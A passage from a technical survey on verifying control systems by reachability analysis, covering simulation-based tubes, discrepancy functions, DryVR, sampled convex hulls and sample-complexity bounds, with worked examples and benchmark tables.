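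A sound forward analysis therefore checks the entire box. If the computed next set lies inside the target, the box is a valid inner approximation. Otherwise the tool samples again inside the failed box, and after ten failures it returns the empty set.

In the halving loop, let the target be [−0.3, 0.3], so the exact set of starting states that reach it in one step is [−0.6, 0.6]. If the positive samples run from −0.55 to 0.58, CRISP proposes [−0.55, 0.58]. Exact analysis confirms this proposal because the next set, [−0.275, 0.29], lies inside the target. With interval bounds, the next set is computed as [−0.84, 0.855], so the check fails. The largest symmetric box that passes with interval bounds is [−0.2, 0.2], so loose forward analysis makes the inner approximation smaller than it needs to be.

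CRISP found a certified inner set for each of the nine controllers tested on an actuated cart (TORA), the unicycle and an aircraft attitude problem. The earlier method BURNS found larger sets for TORA, without a separate check, but none with nonzero volume for the unicycle or the attitude problem. On the attitude problem, BURNS had to search the whole six-dimensional domain for rare points and used up to 50 million samples, while CRISP samples only from the much smaller outer approximation.

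The next table compares the total time to prove both the reach and avoid requirements. Forward analysis needs one run for both, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Problem | Forward analysis only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, small controller | 2 s | 17 s |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 s | 573 s |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 s | 12,366 s |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

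Backward analysis helps on the unicycle, where it replaces only the last three of 50 steps. On the attitude problem, FABRIC proves the avoid requirement faster than forward analysis, but proving the reach requirement alone takes longer than the entire forward analysis. Only the reach proof needs inner approximations, and each candidate box obtained from samples requires another forward check.

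## How can one simulation cover a whole neighbourhood of initial states?

In the methods described so far, a reachability tool computes the sound sets, and simulations are only used to choose where to apply it or what to try to prove. A sound set can also be built around a simulation. Suppose we can prove that every trajectory starting within 0.1 of the simulation's initial state stays within 0.3 of the simulated trajectory. A tube of radius 0.3 around the simulation then contains all of these trajectories, so one simulation covers infinitely many initial states.

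A discrepancy function provides this kind of bound. Write ξ(x, t) for the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, require a discrepancy function β to be continuous and to meet two conditions:

1. ‖ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)‖ ≤ β(x, x′, t) for all initial states x and x′ and all times t.
2. For every t, β(x, x′, t) goes to 0 as x′ approaches x.

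Condition 1 makes the tube sound, and condition 2 lets a tool tighten the tube by starting from a smaller neighbourhood. The trajectories don't have to converge over time, so unstable systems have discrepancy functions too. *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* (2014) uses a more general definition, which replaces the distance with any suitable smooth function that is zero only when the two states are the same.

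### Cover, simulate and widen

The verification tool C2E2 is built around the following algorithm.

1. Cover the initial set with balls whose centres are initial states.
2. Simulate the system from each centre.
3. Widen each simulation, at every time, by the largest discrepancy between the centre and any other state in its ball.
4. Accept a ball if its tube avoids the unsafe set. If the simulated trajectory itself certainly enters the unsafe set, stop and report a counterexample.
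5. Replace every other ball with smaller balls that cover it, make the simulation more precise, and return to step 2.
6. Report that the system is safe once every ball has been accepted.

The result is sound wherever the centres lie, because every initial state is in some ball and the tube for that ball contains the state's trajectory. As with other outer approximations, an overlap between a tube and the unsafe set is inconclusive. The algorithm refines a ball only when its tube touches the unsafe set, unlike methods that split by comparison with a sampled hull.

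### Why the algorithm terminates

A system is robustly safe if its reachable set stays some positive distance from the unsafe set. Suppose that distance is 0.05. By condition 2, small enough balls have tubes with a radius below 0.05, including the simulation error. Every point of such a tube is within 0.05 of a real trajectory, so the tube can't touch the unsafe set and the algorithm accepts the ball.

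A system is robustly unsafe if some trajectory goes far enough into the unsafe set that a small region around it is also unsafe. The algorithm can never accept a ball containing the start of that trajectory, so it keeps refining there until a simulation also enters the unsafe set. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2018) also halves the time step at each refinement, which helps the algorithm catch brief violations between time points.

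If the reachable set only touches the edge of the unsafe set, the algorithm may refine forever. Donzé and Maler (2007), in *Systematic Simulation Using Sensitivity Analysis*, avoid this by having their algorithm return "uncertain" when its tubes are narrower than a precision δ but some still touch the unsafe set. On a 50-dimensional affine system with a limit of 2.6, the algorithm proved safety using one trajectory. With a limit of 2.5, it returned "uncertain" after 25 trajectories at δ = 0.1 and found a violation after 63 at δ = 0.01.

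Fan and Mitra's results for a robot arm with four state variables show how the work increases near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Every row uses the same initial set and ten-second horizon.

| Unsafe if the angle exceeds | Result | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | 5 | 0.4 s |
| 2.5 | safe | 9 | 0.6 s |
| 2.17 | safe | 29 | 1.4 s |
| 2.15 | safe | 161 | 6.7 s |
| 2.14 | unsafe | 45 | 2.0 s |
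| 2.13 | unsafe | 35 | 1.6 s |
| 2.1 | unsafe | 1 | 0.3 s |

### Bounding how fast trajectories separate

The simplest discrepancy function uses a Lipschitz constant. If the system is dx/dt = f(x) and f has Lipschitz constant L, then

β(x, x′, t) = ‖x − x′‖ e^{Lt}.

This bound assumes that trajectories always separate as fast as the Lipschitz constant L allows, even when they are converging. For dx/dt = −x, L is 1, so a ball of radius 0.1 gets a bound of 0.1e³ = 2.01 at t = 3. The true radius is 0.1e⁻³ = 0.005, about 400 times smaller. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) warns that even a moderately large L can overwhelm the algorithm with refinements.

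Donzé and Maler instead calculate how the simulated trajectory responds to a small change in its initial state. This response is the sensitivity matrix s(t), which starts as the identity matrix and follows

ds/dt = J(t) s,

where J(t) is the Jacobian of f (the matrix of its partial derivatives) at the simulated state. A solver can compute s alongside the simulation. For a ball of radius ε, the estimated tube radius is ‖s(t)‖ε. This is exact for affine systems, and it gives the correct 0.005 for dx/dt = −x.

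For nonlinear systems, the estimate has an error of up to Mε², where M is usually unknown. For example, a simulation of dx/dt = x² from 0 stays at 0, where the Jacobian 2x is also 0. The sensitivity therefore remains 1, and the estimated radius stays at its initial value of 0.1. But the trajectory from 0.1 is 0.1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches 0.143 at t = 3 and goes to infinity as t approaches 10, so a tube based on this estimate misses reachable states.

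A sound bound has to cover the Jacobian throughout the tube, and the matrix measure gives one that can also recognise convergence. For a matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h decreases to 0.

Over a short time h, the linear system dx/dt = Ax multiplies the difference between two states by approximately I + hA. The matrix measure μ(A) is therefore the fastest rate at which the system can lengthen any difference, and it is negative if every difference shrinks. With Euclidean distance, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. It is never larger than ‖A‖, which is used in the Lipschitz bound. For example, if A = −1, then ‖A‖ = 1 but μ(A) = −1.

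If μ(J) ≤ c everywhere between two trajectories, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of e^{ct}. Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, build tubes from this fact, with bounds on μ supplied by the user. Fan and Mitra compute the bounds automatically, repeating three steps for each time step of length τ:

1. Use the Lipschitz constant to compute a coarse tube for this time step only.
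2. Find an upper bound b on the matrix measure of the Jacobian over the whole coarse tube. To do this, evaluate the Jacobian at the tube's centre and add a bound on how much it varies.
3. Multiply the radius by e^{bτ} and discard the coarse tube.

For dx/dt = −x with τ = 0.1 and an initial radius of 0.1, the coarse tube has radius 0.1e^{0.1} = 0.111. The Jacobian is −1 throughout this tube, so the radius shrinks from 0.1 to 0.1e^{−0.1} = 0.090 over the first step. After 30 steps it is 0.005. The Lipschitz growth doesn't accumulate because each coarse tube is used for only one step.

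For dx/dt = x², the Jacobian reaches 2r in a tube of radius r. With very short steps, the computed radius is 0.1/(1 − 0.2t), or 0.25 at t = 3.

| Radius at t = 3 | dx/dt = −x | dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 2.01 | no global constant exists |
| Linearised sensitivity | 0.005 | 0.10 (too small) |
| Local Jacobian bounds | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| True value | 0.005 | 0.143 |

### Choosing better coordinates

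The matrix measure depends on how we measure distance. Fan and Mitra use the example dx₁/dt = 3x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, whose trajectories are ellipses. In Euclidean distance the matrix measure is 1, so the bound on the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of 22,000 over ten seconds. But x₁² + 3x₂² stays constant for the difference between any two trajectories, so the actual Euclidean distance never grows by more than a factor of √3.

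Fan and Mitra choose coordinates from the eigenvectors of the Jacobian. Each change of coordinates multiplies the bound by a constant (√3 in this example), so the method keeps the same coordinates for several time steps. On one robot-arm problem, changing coordinates cut the number of simulations from 1,159 to 81.

*Locally Optimal Reach Set Over-approximation for Nonlinear Systems* (Fan, Kapinski and colleagues, 2016) uses optimisation to find the distance measure with the lowest growth rate. In a two-dimensional nonlinear example, this lowers the rate from 1.02 to −0.3, so the tube shrinks instead of growing. However, the number of constraints doubles with each Jacobian entry that varies over the tube. A version with one constraint gives a rate of 0.31 in the same example.

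### How many simulations does a cover need?

Covering [−1, 1]ⁿ with boxes that extend 0.1 from their centres along each axis requires 10ⁿ simulations. Euclidean balls of radius 0.1 require more if their centres form a grid, because the largest cube that fits inside each ball extends only 0.1/√n from its centre along each axis.

| State variables | Boxes | Balls on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
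| 2 | 100 | 225 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 244 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The radius that one simulation can cover depends on the discrepancy function. Take four independent copies of dx/dt = −x with initial set [−1, 1]⁴, and suppose each box may extend at most 0.1 from its centre at t = 3. With the Lipschitz bound, each initial box can extend only about 0.005 from its centre, so covering the set takes 201 simulations per axis, or 1.6 billion in total. With the matrix measure, one simulation from the origin is enough, because a box that initially extends 1 from its centre shrinks to 0.05 by t = 3.

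Contraction also lets Maidens and Arcak analyse a model of protein production with up to about 200 state variables. They need only one ball because its tube shrinks over time.

When the tube doesn't have this much room, the number of simulations can increase suddenly. When Fan and Mitra tested a seven-dimensional model of a fixed-wing drone, they needed one simulation for an initial set of diameter 20, 257 for 40 and 24,001 for 50, which took 25 minutes. Another test, on a helicopter model with 28 state variables, needed 585 simulations. Covering a 28-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2²⁸ (about 268 million) of them, so the refinement can't have halved the radius in every direction.

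For an n-dimensional linear system, n simulations are enough to compute the trajectory from any initial state, so there is no need to cover the initial set with neighbourhoods. *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions* (Bak and Duggirala) runs one simulation for each coordinate direction and combines the results. An affine system needs one more simulation, from the origin. *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster* (Bak, 2018) improves the algorithm and verifies a model with 10,922 dimensions in 3.4 seconds. The method doesn't extend to a linear plant with a ReLU controller unless each neuron's input keeps the same sign, because otherwise the closed loop is only piecewise affine.

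### What soundness requires

An ordinary simulation returns approximate points, but a proof requires sets that are guaranteed to contain the exact trajectory. A validated simulation provides such a set at each time point, and the convex hull of two successive sets must contain the trajectory between them. For example, if a state moves around a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, its path bulges up to 0.00125 outside the straight line between points 0.1 seconds apart, so the sets must be wide enough for their hull to include this bulge. Fan and Mitra name CAPD and VNODE-LP as libraries that compute validated simulations.

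Integration errors also grow or shrink along the trajectory. Maidens and Arcak show that if each step adds an error of at most K, the total error bound e follows

e_{i+1} = e^{cτ} e_i + K.

The tube must include the simulation's accumulated numerical error as well as the discrepancy. For dx/dt = −x, with an error of at most K = 0.001 per step and 30 steps of 0.1, the bound on the total error is 0.010 with the exponential rate c = −1, but 0.18 with the Lipschitz rate of 1.

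Fan and Mitra's experiments don't fully meet these requirements. They used Matlab's standard solver and treated its absolute error tolerance as the error bound. But the tolerance only controls the solver's estimate of the error, and the true error may be larger. Their "safe" results are therefore proofs only if the true errors stayed within the tolerance.

The Jacobian bound must hold throughout the tube, including between the simulated points. Fan and Mitra's pseudocode for changing coordinates has a gap here. The proof requires a bound on how much the symmetric part of the transformed Jacobian varies over the tube, but the pseudocode computes a different quantity, which mixes transformed and untransformed matrices. The proof doesn't show that this quantity is large enough to serve as that bound.

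### Benchmark results from 2015 and 2018

Fan and Mitra compared their 2015 prototype with Flow*, a tool that computes outer approximations directly from the differential equations. They used a ten-second horizon and a 30-minute time limit.

| System | State variables | Simulations | Prototype | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 9 | 0.4 s | 11.2 s |
| Lorenz attractor | 3 | 570 | 14.0 s | 53.4 s |
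| Robot arm | 4 | 81 | 4.7 s | 169 s |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 185 | 13.2 s | 258 s |
| Fixed-wing drone | 7 | 321 | 20.8 s | no result |
| Helicopter (linear) | 28 | 585 | 67.7 s | no result |

The prototype had an advantage over Flow* because users had to supply the Jacobian, a bound on the Lipschitz constant and a function that bounds the Jacobian's variation, while Flow* needs only the equations. The prototype's running times also come from the version that changes coordinates, so they depend on the gap in the pseudocode as well as on the solver's tolerance.

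In 2018, Fan and colleagues used C2E2 to verify transistor circuits whose equations can contain hundreds of logarithmic and exponential terms. With a ramp input, verification took 14 or 21 seconds for an inverter, depending on the model, 17 minutes for a NOR gate and 38 minutes for an OR gate. They managed to convert four models for Flow*, which verified none of them.

The same paper describes a case where the bound becomes useless. When an OR gate's output is fed back into one of its inputs, the output can hover between 0 and 1 before settling. Nearby trajectories separate quickly there, and the computed tube grows to several thousand volts because the exponential bound doesn't include the physical limits on the voltage.

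### What a neural controller adds

None of these benchmark systems has a neural controller. A neural controller makes a useful discrepancy function harder to find, for three reasons.

Donzé and Maler, and Fan and colleagues in their 2016 paper, assume that the system's equations are continuously differentiable. A ReLU controller has a kink where a neuron switches on, so it isn't differentiable there. Suppose dx/dt = −x + u, with u = 3 ReLU(x − 0.05). A simulation from 0 stays at 0, and judging by its sensitivity, a ball of radius 0.1 around it shrinks to radius 0.005 by t = 3. But the trajectory from 0.1 starts beyond the kink and reaches about 10 by then. A sound method has to allow for the slopes on both sides of the kink, here −1 and 2. Using the larger slope gives a bound of 0.1e⁶ ≈ 40, which is loose but valid.

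**Held control inputs.** Digital controllers usually update the control at fixed intervals and hold it constant in between. For example, if dx/dt = u and the controller sets u = −x every h seconds, each period multiplies the state by 1 − h. With h = 2.5 the factor is −1.5 and the loop is unstable, although it would contract if the control were updated continuously, since the continuous-time Jacobian is −1.

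With h = 0.05 the loop is stable, and a ball of radius 0.1 shrinks to 0.0046 after 60 periods. To prove this, we have to account for the link between state and control. If we know only that the controls of two trajectories differ by at most the distance between their states, the radius may grow by 5% per period, which gives a bound of 1.87 after 60 periods. As in the first section, this bound does not use the fact that the control pushes the state back.

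In their circuit tests, Fan and colleagues avoid a related problem by fixing the input signal in advance, so every trajectory receives the same input and the input doesn't push them apart. This doesn't work for feedback, where each trajectory has its own control input. A tool can instead treat a whole control period as one function of the state at the start of the period, and bound that function's derivative.

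A common bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' norms, which is 125 for three layers with norm 5. If the whole loop has a constant of 125, even the coarse tube for one step of 0.05 seconds is 518 times as wide as the initial ball. Steps of 0.001 seconds reduce this factor to 1.13, but the tool then needs 50 times as many steps. The bound on the Jacobian's variation must also be tight, or the tool will not detect the contraction that the controller produces.

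Recent tools deal with some of these problems by propagating sets instead of widening simulations. Linear bounds on a ReLU hold on both sides of the kink, so they don't need a derivative. Such tools can also handle held controls, as the ARCH-COMP pendulum proofs show. Growth rates are still useful for deciding when to split a cell, as in the contraction-guided method. Shen and Chou's quadrotor tests showed that long horizons remain hard.

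Another approach learns from simulations how large the reachable set is, instead of deriving a discrepancy function from the equations. *NeuReach* does this for an eight-dimensional system with a neural controller and estimates a reachable set in about 0.3 milliseconds. Its guarantee is statistical, so an estimated set may miss some reachable states.

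## What remains of the guarantee when sensitivity is estimated from samples?

A discrepancy function derived from the plant's equations turns each simulation into a set guaranteed to contain every trajectory that starts close enough to the simulated one. But many systems are available only as simulators, and many neural controllers have Lipschitz bounds too loose to be useful. Several methods therefore use simulations to estimate how fast trajectories separate. Their remaining guarantees depend on which premises of the soundness argument they replace with samples.

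### A grid and a known Lipschitz constant

Let f map each initial state to the state at some fixed later time. Suppose f has a known Lipschitz constant L, and every initial state x lies within δ of some simulated initial state x_i. Then

‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ ≤ L‖x − x_i‖ ≤ Lδ,

so widening every simulated end state by Lδ gives a set that contains the whole reachable set. This is a proof, with no probability attached.

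In the scalar loop that halves its state, L is 0.5. Every point of [−1, 1] is within 0.4 of one of the simulated initial states −0.8, 0 and 0.6. Widening the end states −0.4, 0 and 0.3 by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on each side therefore gives [−0.6, 0.5], which contains the true set [−0.5, 0.5].

We now draw the initial states at random and keep L. We divide the initial set into M cells of width δ, each with probability q of receiving a given sample. The chance that N samples leave some cell empty is at most Me^{−qN}. If no cell is empty, every initial state has a sample within δ of it in every coordinate. For [−1, 1] and δ = 0.1, this argument needs 120 random samples for 95% confidence, while a grid needs 10. In four dimensions, it needs about 2.4 million, while a grid needs 10,000.

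The confidence here refers to containment of the entire reachable set. Because the initial set is known, a tool can check after sampling whether the samples cover it. If they do, the result no longer depends on that confidence and is again a proof.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant L weakens the guarantee more. The obvious estimate is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among the samples, which can never exceed the true constant. Take the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 3 ReLU(x − 0.9), which is steep only above 0.9. The same three simulations give the same end states and an estimate of 0.5, so the computed set is still [−0.6, 0.5]. But the state 1 moves to 0.8, outside this set. Using the true constant, 3.5, would have raised the upper edge to 1.7. Lew and Pavone (2020) note in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* that published estimators of Lipschitz constants scale well but are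 not guaranteed to return upper bounds.

### How DryVR fits a discrepancy function

DryVR, from Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, verifies systems that switch between modes, such as a car that cruises, brakes and changes lanes. The user supplies a graph of the permitted switches and a black-box simulator for each mode. For each mode, DryVR looks for constants K and γ such that any two trajectories satisfy

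‖ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ K e^{γt}.

Taking logarithms gives

ln(‖ξ(x, t) − ξ(x′, t)‖ / ‖x − x′‖) ≤ γt + ln K.

Each pair of trajectories now gives a point at each time, with time on one axis and the logarithm of the growth on the other. The inequality holds at every point if the line γt + ln K lies on or above all of them, so a linear program can find γ and ln K. For dx/dt = −x, all the points lie on the line −t, which gives γ = −1 and K = 1.

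DryVR can only fit the line to sampled points. Its error is the probability that a new random point, meaning a random pair of trajectories at a random time, lies above the line. Fan and colleagues state that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − a if the number of sampled points is at least

k ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/a).

For ε = 0.01 and a = 0.05, that is 300 points.

This number is too small. The proof uses (1 − ε)^k, the probability that k draws all miss a fixed set of bad points. But DryVR chooses the line after seeing the draws, precisely so that none of them lies above it, so the bad set depends on the draws. Scenario optimisation, the theory of optimising under randomly sampled constraints, covers this case. For two fitted parameters, it bounds the probability of failure by

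(1 − ε)^k + kε(1 − ε)^{k−1},

which is about 20% for 300 points. Getting it down to 5% takes 473.

The points must also be independent, so each one needs a fresh pair of simulations, or 946 simulations in total. DryVR instead runs 10 to 20 simulations and reuses them across all pairs and at 100 to 10,000 time points. The resulting points are far from independent, so even the corrected formula doesn't apply.

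The tests on fresh data are more informative. For each mode, Fan and colleagues drew 1,000 new simulations and checked every pair at every time. With more than 10 training simulations, the fitted bound held for 96% of these points, and with more than 20 it held for over 99.9%.

### Why 99.9% of pairs is not 99.9% of tubes

A tube is correct only if the bound holds between its centre and every other state in its ball, at every time. Suppose 0.05% of initial states lead to trajectories that veer away from all the others. About 0.1% of random pairs include such a state, so the fitted bound could pass the test at 99.9%. Yet the tubes meant to contain those trajectories may all fail to do so, and if those trajectories are the only ones that end in a collision, DryVR reports the system as safe.

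Random pairs of states are also mostly far apart, whereas verification uses nearby pairs. In [−1, 1]⁴, two random states lie within 0.1 of each other in every coordinate about once in 11,000 draws. A bound could therefore fail for every pair that close and still fail on less than 0.01% of random pairs. Distant pairs can also fail to reveal local growth. In the steep loop above, the distance between the states 0.9 and 1 grows by a factor of 3.5, while the distance between −1 and 1 shrinks from 2 to 1.3.

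A better-targeted test would fix the tube first, then simulate from random initial states in its ball. If 300 new simulations all stay inside the tube, then with 95% confidence, so do those from at least 99% of the initial states in the ball. The simple formula is valid here because the tube doesn't depend on the test samples. This is still a coverage guarantee, so trajectories from up to 1% of the ball could leave the tube.

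DryVR's soundness theorem assumes that every learned function is a true discrepancy function, which avoids these problems. Under that assumption, DryVR's "safe" verdicts are proofs, provided the simulations are exact or validated. Before verifying, DryVR looks for violations among random executions. In a benchmark where one car overtakes another, it took 208 seconds to report the manoeuvre safe when the other car started at positions 14 to 16, and 153 seconds to report it unsafe for positions 4 to 6.5.

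GoTube uses local estimates instead of one curve for all pairs. It was built for neural ODEs, which are differential equations whose right-hand side is a neural network. A control loop with a neural controller that acts continuously has a similar form. As *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) describes, GoTube estimates how much the flow expands locally and constructs tubes whose bounds hold with a stated probability. Local estimates avoid the trouble with distant pairs. But an expansion rate measured at one state bounds the rate at nearby states only if something limits how quickly the rate can change, so the guarantee still depends on an assumption about the dynamics.

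### Random hulls and what convergence means

Lew and Pavone's algorithm, randUP, uses samples without estimating sensitivity. It draws random initial states, parameters and disturbances, simulates each combination, and returns the convex hull of the simulated states at each time. It keeps each parameter fixed along a trajectory, which step-by-step methods often fail to do. For example, suppose x⁺ = θx, x starts at 1, and θ is either 1 or 2 throughout. After two steps, x is 1 or 4. A method that lets θ change between steps also includes 2.

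The hull depends on which samples are drawn, so Lew and Pavone treat it as a random set. They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the hull converges with probability 1 to the convex hull of the true reachable set. The proof requires the dynamics to be continuous and the uncertain quantities to be bounded. The sampling distribution only has to give every open region that overlaps the reachable set a positive chance of receiving a sample.

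The hull of the samples can converge to the reachable set without ever containing it. If the reachable set is a disc, for example, the hull is a polygon inside it however many samples we draw. Lew and Pavone report tighter sets and faster computation than existing methods, including on a 13-dimensional spacecraft model, but any sampled hull is tighter than a sound outer approximation of the same shape.

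Padding the hull is the obvious repair, but a padded hull can converge to the true hull without containing it. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) proves that a hull padded by a constant ε converges to the true hull padded by ε. The padded hull still converges if the padding shrinks as the number of samples M grows, for example as 1/M. In the halving loop with uniform samples, a hull padded by 1/M contains the true interval only about 40% of the time, even for very large M. On a uniformly sampled unit square, a hull of 100 points padded by 0.01 contains any given corner at most 1% of the time.

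To choose a padding that works for a finite sample, we need to know how large the gaps can be. According to Liu and colleagues, the follow-up's finite-sample guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant, a lower bound on the sampling density and a condition on the shape of the initial set. These are essentially the premises of the grid argument.

Smoothness of the boundary makes the padding smaller. Suppose every boundary point lies within δ of a sampled boundary point. On a circle of radius r, the hull then misses the true edge by at most

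δ²/(2r),

or 0.005 for δ = 0.1 and r = 1. At the corner of a square, it can miss by δ/√2, or 0.07. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) develops error bounds for images of sets with smooth boundaries and reports a factor-of-two improvement on an earlier bound for convex sets. The version of the earlier bound for images needs a continuously differentiable map with an inverse. ReLU controllers have kinks and initial sets are often boxes with corners, so neural feedback loops often can't use this result.

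The algorithm in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) samples only from the surface of a sphere, which reduces the problem by one dimension. The paper finds that plain sampling significantly underestimates the hull. The algorithm produces better estimates, but its accuracy still falls as the number of uncertain variables grows.

### Sampling where the hull is still growing

Uniform samples mostly land in the interior and leave the hull unchanged. Lew and Pavone therefore propose adversarial sampling, which works like the gradient attacks in branch and bound but needs no specification. In the form that Liu and colleagues tested, it repeats four steps:

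1. Compute the mean c and covariance of all end states so far.
2. Score each current initial state by the squared distance of its end state from c, scaled by the inverse covariance.
3. Move each initial state along the gradient of this score, and project it back into the initial set.
4. Simulate from the new initial states and add the end states to the collection.

The scaling keeps the search from moving outward only in the direction where the end states spread furthest. If they spread ten times as far in one direction as in another, a point 0.1 out along the narrow direction scores as high as a point 1 out along the wide one.

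Theorems about independent samples don't cover the adversarial points, which depend on earlier ones, but they do apply to the first batch, which is sampled independently. Adding reachable points never shrinks the sampled hull or extends it beyond the true hull, so any bound on how much the first batch misses still holds after the adversarial points are added.

Liu and colleagues compared the two sampling rules on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, and fitted the error as a power of the number of samples. The fitted powers imply that halving the error requires multiplying the number of samples by the following factors.

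| State variables | Uniform | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

The paper concludes that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. In these experiments, however, it changes the fitted power. Both columns still grow quickly with dimension. With very few samples, adversarial sampling can do worse because the points cluster in a few extreme directions.

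### What learned sensitivities can prove

Neural networks can learn sensitivity too. In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala (2020) train one network to predict how a change in the initial state moves the state at time t, and another to predict the reverse, which they call inverse sensitivity. Both typically learn from 30 or 50 simulated trajectories.

The inverse network helps steer simulations towards a chosen target. Each round simulates from an initial state, measures the gap between the end state and the target, and uses the network to predict which change in the initial state would close the gap. The next round starts from the changed state. In the halving loop, a simulation from 0.6 ends at 0.3. If the target is 0.45, closing the gap of 0.15 takes a change of 0.3. If the network's predictions are 20% too small, it gives 0.24, so the next simulation starts from 0.84 and ends at 0.42.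 The one after that ends at 0.444, so the gap shrinks by a factor of five each time.

Each step ends in a real simulation, so a violation found this way needs no separate replay. The forward network can also estimate a reachable set, but with no bound on the largest error. Its mean relative error was 0.20 on a six-dimensional quadrotor and 0.79 on a two-dimensional car problem.

The successor has "provable" in its full title. What Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, prove is that the search converges to a neighbourhood of its target. Suppose that by time t the distance between any two trajectories has changed by a factor between η₁ and η₂, and that the network's relative error is at most ε_rel, with a small absolute error on top. The guarantee then requires

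ε_rel < η₁/η₂,

along with conditions on the absolute error and the step size. If some differences halve while others double, the relative error must stay below 25%. If this happens three times in a row, it must stay below about 1.6%. The absolute error determines how close to the target the search is certain to get.

The theorem requires the error bound to hold at every state in the domain, for every small displacement and up to time t, but Goyal and colleagues measured mean relative errors, from 4.2% to 17% over 20 benchmarks. The theorem also allows the search to use any initial state, whereas a falsifier must stay inside the given initial set. The version they evaluated learns only the direction of the change and sets its length by a separate rule, which the theorem doesn't cover.

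NExG does not guarantee that a set contains all trajectories. Goyal and colleagues report that, as a falsifier, it found violations in fewer iterations than S-TaLiRo. Training its network took 8 to 14 minutes per system.

### How many samples does an accurate set require?

Coverage of 99.9% still allows an estimated set to miss a rare branch of trajectories far from all the others. Liu and colleagues therefore measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the other set. They assume three things:

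- A ball of some radius r₀ can touch every boundary point from inside the initial set, which rules out thin spikes and sharp corners.
- The dynamics dx/dt = F(x) have Lipschitz constant L.
- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the initial set.

Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the n-dimensional initial set. With confidence 1 − a, every reachable state lies within r of a sampled end state at time T if the number of samples N satisfies

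N ≥ (4ⁿ/ρ)(e^{LT}R/r)ⁿ [ln(8ⁿ(e^{LT}R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/a)].

The proof is the cell argument from the start of this section. Each ball of radius r at time T contains the image of an initial ball of radius e^{−LT}r, and enough samples will hit all of these initial balls.

The first assumption excludes boxes because they have corners. But the proof needs only that a small ball around any initial state has at least 1/2ⁿ of its volume inside the set. A box meets this condition, with equality at its corners, so the bound applies to boxes as long as the balls are no wider than the box.

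The density assumption matters in practice. In one experiment on a disc, the mean error after a million samples was 0.007 with uniform sampling, but 0.18 when the density fell to zero at the edge as the fourth power of the distance to the edge. Testers who choose the distribution themselves can avoid this problem.

The paper also proves a lower bound. If

N < (1/2ⁿ⁺¹)(e^{LT}R/r)ⁿ ln(1/(2a)),

then every estimator based on independent end states has some problem on which its error exceeds r with probability greater than a. The proof uses two initial sets, each a ball with a small hole, which differ only in where the hole is. The flow dx/dt = Lx magnifies the holes until the two end sets are more than 2r apart. An estimator can tell them apart only if a sample lands where the other set has its hole. For n = 4, R = 1, r = 0.1, L = 1 and T = 3, about one sample in 100 million does so.

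With the same values, uniform sampling and 95% confidence, the two bounds grow as follows.

| Horizon T | Lower bound | Sufficient number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 3 | 117 million | 14 trillion |
| 5 | 349 billion | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

Each extra unit of time multiplies the lower bound by e⁴, or about 55. With 12 state variables, the factor would be e¹², or about 163,000. The gap between the columns is wide because Liu and colleagues prove agreement only up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension.

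These are worst cases over all systems with the same constants. For a particular system, the number of samples needed depends on the smallest probability, over all reachable states, that a sampled end state lands within r of that state. For dx/dt = −x, L is also 1, but the end states move closer together as T grows, so fewer samples are needed. A system whose controller stabilises the plant can therefore need far fewer samples than the worst case for its L, but the exponential growth still applies to a closed loop that keeps expanding volumes.

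The lower bound doesn't quite describe verification, where we know the initial set, including any holes in it, but a similar limit applies when the dynamics are a black box. Suppose the initial set is a known ball of radius R, and we know only that the map from initial to final state has Lipschitz constant M. If some initial state x lies farther than r/M from every simulated one, two different maps fit all the simulations. In one, a certain coordinate of the final state is zero everywhere. In the other, that coordinate equals r at x and falls to zero with slope M before reaching any simulated state. No method can then rule out the second map, however the simulations were chosen.

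Ruling it out requires at least (MR/r)ⁿ simulations, because that many balls of radius r/M are needed to fill the volume of the initial set. For M = e^{LT}, this number has the same exponential form as the bound of Liu and colleagues. Adversarial sampling can't reduce it, and the grid with Lipschitz padding exceeds it by at most a factor that depends on the dimension. Using fewer simulations requires more information about the system than a single constant provides, for example bounds on the Jacobian that reveal contraction.

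## How is a large controller verified through a smaller surrogate?

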